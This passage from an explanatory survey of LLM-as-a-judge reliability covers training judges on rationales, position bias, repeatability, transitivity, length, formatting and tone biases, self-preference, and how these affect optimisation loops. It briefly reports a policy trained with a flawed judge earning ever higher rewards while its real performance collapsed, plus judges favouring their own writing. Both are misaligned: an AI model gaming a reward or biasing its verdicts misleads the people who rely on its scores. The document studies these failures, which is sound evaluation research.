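Judges trained on verdicts alone can become worse at explaining them. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, which was higher when the judge found more of the expert's points and listed them early. The judge received no reward for a wrong verdict, or for a right verdict with none of the expert's reasons. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. The better reasons hardly carried over to creative writing, however, where consistency rose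 only from 0.24 to 0.25. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

DeCert uses its scores to choose training examples. For each pair of responses, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgements from two models. If some verdicts were right and some wrong, they trained the judge to prefer the best judgement to the worst, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. If all eight were right, the verdicts alone gave the judge nothing to learn from, so they trained it to prefer the best-argued judgement to the worst-argued, as long as their quality scores differed by more than 0.25.

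On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0% for Llama-3.1-8B (14.8 percentage points) and from 53.6% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B (9.3 points). The training had not included swapped pairs or any reward for consistency between orders. But the baseline is the untrained models, so these gains include the benefit of learning from correct verdicts. Adding the comparisons between well-argued and badly argued correct verdicts to verdict-only training raised the same kind of accuracy by less, 6.2 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench.

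A judge's reasons also seem to matter when the judge is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but the rate of spurious correctness was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B received ever higher rewards as its performance on independent tests collapsed.

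Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B as a judge, either on verdicts alone or with R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the rationale also identifies the decisive reason. The table shows the results, including the average score of a Qwen3-8B policy trained with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

| Training of the judge | Judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with the wrong reason | Policy's average score |
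|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Most of the policy's improvement was on tests of general conversation, which judge models also mark, while its mathematics and coding results stayed about the same or fell slightly. Across the judges tested, the policy's later performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the reason were right, and 0.37 with verdict accuracy alone. Both figures come from only a handful of judges, and the collapse with RRM-32B may account for much of the difference between them.

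Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit. A policy trained with their reason-trained judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with a verdict-only judge. On difficult prompts the gain was only 2.1 points, within the margin of error.

None of this training directly rewards faithfulness, so a judge could learn to write reasons that the marking model approves of while deciding on other grounds. However, these judges write their reasons before giving a verdict, so the improvement in verdicts, including verdicts that hold in both orders, suggests that the reasons influence the choice to some extent.

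### What a false reason does to the next edit

A correct verdict with a bad reason keeps the right version but misdirects the next edit. In a loop to improve the advertisements for Tips, both o3-mini and o3 would have kept Response B. A proposer that followed o3-mini's reasons might then add more emoji, while one that followed o3's could add the idea of playing in advance, whose absence was the only fault the expert found in the winner.

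If a misleading rationale leads to a worse candidate, an accurate judge rejects that candidate and the loop loses one round. But the judge may favour the same superficial features it praised in the rationale, and then the loop accepts the change. In Feedback Descent, the bad advice also stays in the history and can make the search perform worse, as shuffled feedback did on molecules.

Unfaithful reasons cause a different problem. If buyers want to know about the lid, mentioning it improves the description, even if the lid didn't affect the judge's verdict. But the improved version may still lose if the judge is deciding based on something its explanation left out.

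True reasons can also mislead when they are incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained why a request had been denied in cases with more than one reason. Three judges rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct (4 or 5 out of 5). An exact check then showed whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. The ratings barely distinguished advice that would work from advice that wouldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When one of the judges instead rated whether the change would succeed, it scored 0.96. A loop that checks rationales before passing them on should therefore check whether the suggested edit would fix the problem, using a judge that has done well on that question in cases with known answers.

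## How accurate and repeatable the verdicts are

An optimisation loop can check a rationale before passing it on, but the verdict takes effect immediately because it decides which text the loop keeps that round. Researchers test verdicts by comparing them with a gold measure, swapping the order of the texts, repeating the same question, and checking whether verdicts on different pairs are consistent with each other.

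### Four measurements on one set of verdicts

Suppose the shop has four descriptions of its bottle, which customers rank A, B, C, D from best to worst. A judge compares all six pairs three times. The first two runs present each pair in alphabetical order, and the third reverses the order. The verdicts in this example are invented.

| Pair | Customers prefer | First run | Same question again | Order swapped |
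|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A | A |
| A and C | A | C | C | C |
| A and D | A | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B | B |
| B and D | B | B | D | D |
| C and D | C | C | C | D |

*Agreement* is the share of verdicts that match the gold measure, here the customers' preference. In the first run the judge is wrong only about the pair A and C, so agreement is 5 out of 6, or 83%.

*Repeatability* is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the identical question again. Only the verdict on B and D changes, so repeatability is also 83%.

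*Order stability* is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the two texts are swapped. Two of the six verdicts change, which gives a stability of 67% and a *flip rate* of 33%. One of these flips may be due to chance, since the verdict on B and D also changed without a swap. Position bias can be measured by counting how often the judge picks the text it sees first. It does so in 8 of the 12 verdicts from the first and third runs, a share of 0.67, which is 0.17 above the 0.5 expected without bias.

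*Transitivity* means that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. This judge violates it by picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. An optimisation loop that started with C could replace it with B, then B with A, then A with C, returning to its starting version even though the judge picked the new version at every step.

Ties can break transitivity more mildly. Under the two-order rule, D ties with both B and C because the judge contradicts itself on those pairs. B and C should then tie as well, but the judge prefers B in both orders. This may be reasonable. If D lies between B and C in quality, its difference from each may be too small for the judge to detect, even though the larger difference between B and C is detectable.

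### Agreement with people and with correct answers

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. MT-Bench measures agreement with human experts' preferences, and JudgeBench measures whether the judge picks the objectively correct answer. The judges were general-purpose models, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it.

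Besides raw agreement, they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from chance. If chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. The table shows eight of the judges. Position bias is the distance from 0.5 described above, measured on MT-Bench.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias |
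|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 79.1% | 0.55 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.45 | 83.8% | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 80.4% | 0.58 | 0.125 |
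| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.192 |

The judges score similarly on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench they range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stay near the top on all three benchmarks. A developer choosing a judge for programs or mathematics would therefore learn little from MT-Bench scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also score higher on JudgeBench than any of the specially trained judges described earlier, although the test conditions differed.

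Chance alone can't explain the large gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three possible outcomes and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, but kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges usually named a winner where people saw a tie.

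Most such benchmarks use answers of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses research reports, surveys, stories and other texts that average about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of judge and instructions, mean accuracy was 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Some tasks asked for scores or rankings, which the researchers converted into preferences, and they counted refusals and overlong inputs as errors. But results were also poor when judges compared two texts directly without a rubric or reference, with accuracy of 51% to 64% on creative writing and 41% to 57% on medical reviews.

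Accuracy fell with length on three of the six data sets, but not on creative writing, and length was not the only difficulty. In one case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a protocol from Anthropic, and received a report of about 14,000 tokens that mostly described a different streaming feature. Qwen3-Max confused the two and scored the report 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. A correct reference raised average accuracy from 55% to 82% on long mathematical and logical analyses, where there was a definite answer to check.

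### How much the order matters

Position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. When every flip favours the same position, as in the bottle example, the bias is half the flip rate. A bias of 0.192 therefore implies that at least 38% of verdicts changed with the order, if there were no ties. A bias near zero does not rule out flips, because flips towards the first text can cancel out flips towards the second.

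Flips were more common on harder questions. Among the 16 judges with measured flip rates, the median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) showed how differently three judges can behave on the same task. Each judge compared pairs of summaries in both orders and replied with a single letter for the first, the second or a tie. The table counts the pairs on which a judge's replies conflicted. The last column shows what the paper's estimates of bias imply for two equally good summaries, ignoring ties.

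| Judge | Conflicting pairs | Chose the first text both times | Chose the second text both times | Chance of choosing the second of two equal texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 99% |

If a loop asked Claude Haiku 4.5 only once per comparison, it would accept almost every candidate that was only as good as the incumbent when the candidate was shown second, and reject almost all of them when it was shown first.

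Yet Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. Their task was different, and their judges wrote out their reasoning instead of replying with one letter. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When its verdicts conflicted, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the school texts and 3% for the essays. A developer therefore has to measure position bias with the prompt and the kind of text that the loop will use.

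A statistical model can also separate the bias from the preference. In Cai, Fan and colleagues' *DIAL* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model gets an extra term, b, for the advantage of coming first:

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, or sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second.

In the earlier example, the judge gave the new bottle description a 90% chance of being better when it came second and 40% when it came first. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the preference without the order effect, and corresponds to a probability of 71%. Half their difference, 1.30, is the advantage of coming second. Averaging the two probabilities directly gave 65%, which understates the preference if the log-odds model is right.

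Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders. They stress that a judge without position bias can still disagree with people, so their method uses a limited number of human comparisons to correct the judges' ranking.

In Chen and colleagues' results on creative writing, the more consistent judge was not the more accurate one. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 10.6% of pairs when the order was swapped, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0%, but their accuracy was 55.9% and 58.4%. If every reply named a winner, a judge that contradicted itself on a pair was right in one of the two orders, so the pair counted as half correct. On the pairs they judged consistently, Kimi was therefore right about 57% of the time and DeepSeek about 72%. Under the two-order rule, DeepSeek would settle far fewer comparisons, but a larger share of its settled verdicts would be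 right.

### Asking the same question again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median pair had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. At 20%, two runs on the same pair would disagree about a third of the time. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

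Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%, but the verdicts on one pair still split evenly. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Repeated voting helps, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the majority verdict across all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 votes to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes.

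These figures probably overstate the problem for current judges on ordinary pairs. Both models are small and old, and the pairs were deliberately close in quality. The order of the versions also varied at random between runs, so some of the changes in verdict reflect position bias rather than chance. However, the test pairs are realistic for a loop that compares versions of similar quality.

A majority vote over repeated runs recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges and repeatability in 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on MT-Bench, but also the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always chose the first text would be perfectly repeatable, so a majority vote over 50 runs would not correct its bias.

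### Cycles and ties

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models' verdicts are transitive in AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark that ranks models by comparing each one with the same baseline model. For each instruction, they had a judge compare three models' answers in pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0% of cases when the three models differed clearly in ability, and in 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 21% to 23% of cases, regardless of the gap in ability.

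Position bias was one cause of non-transitive preferences, which were more common in sets of three answers where the bias was stronger. But some remained even when swapping the order of the answers changed none of the three verdicts, so the judge may also have applied different standards to different pairs. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before giving its verdict reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, and allowing ties increased both.

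The choice of baseline affected the rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models against each possible baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. An optimisation loop has a similar weakness because it compares each candidate only with the current incumbent, and a candidate that wins might have lost to an earlier incumbent.

Later work suggests that true cycles are rare and that most violations involve ties. Brocai and Becker tested six judges on two collections of texts and found no cycles in the sets of three texts they checked. They counted conflicting verdicts as ties, and most of the violations they found were like the one in the bottle example, where D ties with B and C but B beats C. They also cite a 2026 study in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of violations.

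*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts per question that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

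On SAGE's harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to change 4.1 verdicts per question to be consistent. It contradicted itself on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each contradiction needs at least one change, so only about 0.3 of the changes were due to anything else, such as cycles. In an optimisation loop, the two-order rule would therefore catch most of the inconsistency but leave many comparisons undecided.

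### The argument that close pairs matter little

Brocai and Becker argue that these measurements make judges look worse than they are, because most inconsistency occurs when two texts are close in quality, where it does little damage to a ranking.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which verdicts are nearly random on close pairs and nearly certain on distant ones. Reversals are therefore expected on close pairs, but a reversal on a distant pair is strong evidence that something is wrong with the judge. The random reversals on close pairs also tend to cancel out in a ranking, because each text is compared many times, while errors on distant pairs are more likely to push a text's position consistently in one direction.

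Ordinary measurements of agreement give all pairs equal weight, so two judges with the same score can differ greatly in how well they rank. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more of a judge's mistakes fell on distant pairs, the worse its ranking was.

They then tested six real judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge compared every selected pair in both orders. The table shows how often a judge reached the same verdict in both orders, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings (close) and the quarter with the largest (far). The ranking columns give the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one, where 1 is a perfect match.

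| Judge | School texts: close | School texts: far | School texts: ranking | Essays: close | Essays: far | Essays: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 | 74% | 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 | 62% | 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 | 65% | 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 | 77% | 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 | 19% | 53% | 0.668 |
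| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 | 78% | 95% | 0.735 |

Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself on 91% of close pairs of school texts, always by choosing whichever text came first. Its ranking was still almost as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was far more consistent.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.897. The correlation was 0.245 for close pairs and 0.559 for all pairs together, and neither was statistically significant. With only 12 data points from six judges, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation for close pairs.

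Overall consistency may be more informative than this suggests. Feng and colleagues compared 13 judges and found a correlation of 0.89 between how often a judge gave contradictory verdicts and its error rate on questions with known preferences. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a judge that reverses its verdict when the two versions are swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. But the result suggests that consistency can help to tell good judges from bad ones when they differ widely in ability.

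Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and for harder tasks, such as ranking the best models against one another. Their evidence comes only from educational texts, and the essay grades, which run from 1 to 6, are too coarse to separate every pair.

### Whether the argument applies to a loop

Brocai and Becker studied rankings, so applying their argument to a comparison loop is an inference. The argument seems to apply only partly, because a loop involves different pairs and uses the verdicts differently.

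An optimisation loop usually compares a version that has already won several rounds with a light revision of it. After the first few rounds, most pairs are therefore likely to be close in quality, with few of the wide gaps on which judges do well. SAGE comes closest to measuring how judges handle such close pairs. In its easier set, the six answers come from models of very different ability, while in the harder set Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdicts conflicted.

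| Judge | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between people and are not quite comparable. Comparisons among six separate answers also differ from comparisons between an incumbent and its revision. A revision may differ so little that the judge can't tell which is better, but a single corrected error may be easier to notice when the rest of the text is unchanged.

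The second difference is that a loop with a single incumbent can permanently discard the better text after one wrong verdict, because it does not average verdicts. In a ranking, the other comparisons involving the same text outweigh the error.

When two texts are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm in that round. But late in a search, the remaining improvements are equally small, and a judge that can't detect them can't guide the search towards them. Small losses can also add up over many rounds.

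The two-order rule mostly replaces one kind of error with another, because a small improvement often produces conflicting verdicts and the loop then discards it. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 9% of close pairs of school texts, so a loop using it would hardly ever replace its current version, even though the judge produced a reasonable ranking. A fixed standard may help somewhat. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, conflicts fell by 16%.

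A judge's ranking of a varied collection is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in an optimisation loop. A better test uses pairs of incumbents and candidates from earlier searches, with gold labels. The result can depend heavily on the task. Without labels, PrefPO's judge was usually right about explicit writing requirements but close to guessing on ambiguous pronouns.

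## Systematic preferences for length, style and the judge's own writing

When a judge sometimes picks the worse of two similar bottle descriptions by chance, its errors don't push the text in any particular direction. Asking it several times and averaging the answers reduces them. Averaging doesn't correct a preference for longer descriptions, because the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time. The two-order rule doesn't correct it either, because the longer text wins in both orders.

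### How selection amplifies a preference

In a simple model, the judge's margin in favour of a candidate is

m = Δq + c × ΔL

Here Δq is how much better the candidate really is, ΔL is how many words longer it is, and c is how strongly the judge prefers longer text. The judge chooses the candidate if m is above zero.

Suppose c is 0.02 and every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent.

| Round | Incumbent | Candidate | Margin | Incumbent afterwards |
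|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 words | 40 words | +0.2 | 40 words |
| 2 | 40 words | 25 words | −0.3 | 40 words |
| 3 | 40 words | 50 words | +0.2 | 50 words |
| 4 | 50 words | 35 words | −0.3 | 50 words |
| 5 | 50 words | 60 words | +0.2 | 60 words |

The proposer's five changes would leave the word count unchanged if all were accepted, but the description doubles in length because the loop keeps every addition and rejects every cut. Without the judge's preference for length, every margin would be zero and the original 30 words would stay. Random errors might let some candidates win, but cuts would win as often as additions.

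Quality can also fall, because a candidate that is 0.1 worse but 10 words longer has a margin of +0.1 and wins. The judge would also reject a candidate that is 0.1 better but 10 words shorter. If c were negative, the text would shrink. The same formula works for any other feature, such as bullet points or confident phrases. Researchers estimate c by changing one feature of a text while trying to keep the rest the same.

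### Length

Norman and colleagues' evaluation of 21 judges, described earlier, found almost no connection between length and verdicts. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02, so the differences between judges mean little. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one judging prompt. A correlation across ordinary answers can also hide a preference for length, for example if the longer answers in the set are often worse.

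*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length more directly by having models compare 50 answers with versions nearly three times as long that added no facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) had no clear preference, given the small sample. All five models were also among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, so a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a preference for padding.

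Newer judges tend to dislike padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 and two older ones. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed one feature, and checked whether the verdict changed. Because verdicts can also change by chance, they subtracted the share that changed when the judge received the original prompt again.

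The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each judge chose an answer after such a change. The first three changes altered the better answer. In the last column, the change was a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

| Judge | Padding | Invented citation | Emotional tone | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +6 | −16 | +17 |
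| GPT-4o | −4 | −14 | −61 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −32 | −77 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −36 | −55 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −39 | −60 | +7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −38 | −70 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −36 | −68 | +5 |

Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges beyond chance, while padding the worse answer changed at most 3. The prompt had told the judges to ignore length. This penalty for padding may be partly justified, since both answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, and redundant phrases can make it less clear. In a loop, these judges should counteract the growth in the five-round example, but they might also reject a useful addition that is wordy.

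### Formatting and tone

Soumik also compared answers in plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Readers might find formatted text easier to use, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is large for most of the models. A loop guided by one of those models could turn a two-sentence product description into a bulleted list without making it more useful.

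Judges can also prefer an answer for its confident wording, as Tripathi and colleagues showed by making losing answers more assertive. In another of their tests, one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Making the faulty answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of two large judges, especially when it broke only one or two instructions. These judges date from 2024, and Lukassen and colleagues' newer test covers emotional but not confident wording.

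Emotional wording had the opposite effect. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer to a sum about car prices begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" All seven judges chose the better answer less often after such a rewrite, and for the 2026 judges the drop was 55 to 77 points. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so they can't say how much of the drop was due to tone.

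### Citations, majorities and famous names

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had an invented citation, but the 2026 judges chose it less often. Adding an invented source to the better answer changed 26 to 35% of their verdicts beyond chance. Penalising these citations may be reasonable, because some were implausible. For example, an answer about the life of a bird cited a supposed remark by Nelson Mandela about birds leaving the nest. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalise citations too heavily.

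Popular opinion and reputation no longer have much effect on the 2026 judges' verdicts. Adding a claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed at most 6 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. Labelling the worse answer with a strong model's name and the better one with a weak model's name also changed at most 6 of every 100.

This progress doesn't extend to all new judges. Typed decision models return a probability for each option without writing any text, and their median cost was about 1/37 that of the 2026 language models in this test. The claimed majority clearly influenced five of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. It changed 26% and 27% of verdicts for two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

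Most of these influences mainly affect close comparisons, which are common late in a search. Across most of the tests, decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions, and often reversed confident verdicts too.

### The judge's own writing

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favour their own summaries of news articles, and that models better at recognising their own text favour it more. But a judge that prefers its own summary may be right, because a strong model often writes the better summary.

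*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told who had written them. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Strong models made fewer of these errors because they gave fewer wrong answers.

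That 86% doesn't prove that the judge favours its own writing, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising a correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measuring how often the judge chose it. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers 35% of the time, self-preference accounts for 5 percentage points.

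When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On QuALITY, a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% probability of being better, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, other judges still favoured their own answers after the control, Qwen2.5-7B by 4.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.9 and Gemma 2 9B by 22.9.

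*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference where judges had no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but most other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. After adjusting for the quality of each set and the strictness of each judge, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

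The judges scored a set higher when told it was their own selection, whether or not that was true. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, while sets labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores with the first label. An optimisation loop should therefore hide who wrote each text.

### When self-preference affects a loop

Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 0.3 to any text written by its own model. If the same proposer wrote the incumbent and the candidate, either both texts get the bonus or neither does, so it cancels out.

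The judge's bonus for its own writing matters when the incumbent is human-written. If a human description has a quality of 6.0 and the model's first candidate 5.8, a bonus of 0.3 makes the candidate win by 0.1, and the better human text is lost. From then on, both texts come from the model, so the bonus cancels out. The loss happens once and, unlike the growth in length, doesn't increase each round.

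The problem can recur when the proposers come from several model families. A candidate from the judge's own model can replace a text that is up to 0.3 better, and a candidate from another family must then be more than 0.3 better to replace it.

Self-preference may not cancel completely, even with a single proposer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes it as a preference for text that resembles what the judge would write. If so, some of the proposer's candidates will resemble the judge's writing more than others, and the loop can drift towards the judge's style as it did towards longer texts. These are predictions from the margin model, and the studies described here did not test them in a loop.

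### Comparisons and separate scores

Scoring each text separately doesn't automatically remove a preference. If the judge adds 0.02 points per word to every score, the difference between two scores still includes 0.02 points for each extra word in the longer text. Separate scoring helps only if this per-word bonus is smaller when the judge sees one text at a time.

Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that style affects pairwise comparisons more than scores, because their rewrites reversed about four times as many pairwise verdicts as score-based preferences. They also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a league table to sound more assertive, and the models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but changed less in one based on scores. They argue that seeing two texts side by side makes small differences in style more noticeable.

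However, separate scores can also be influenced. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the labels changed scores that judges gave to one set at a time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also measures self-preference with scores, as the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and a more trusted judgement. Separate scores may also look stable partly because they often fail to distinguish between answers, as in Landesberg's test. None of these studies found that scores were more easily influenced than comparisons, but none tested whether the large gap in the 2024 models remains in current ones.

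### Corrections

The most direct correction for length is to estimate c from pairs of equal quality and subtract c × ΔL from each margin. In the five-round example, this would keep the description at 30 words. Dubois and colleagues introduced a related method, length-controlled win rates, in 2024. If c is estimated from ordinary pairs, where longer texts are often better, the correction will also penalise useful additions. A word limit is simpler, because a program can enforce it without using the judge.

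Soumik tested several changes to the judging prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of the changes reduced the preference for length in every judge.

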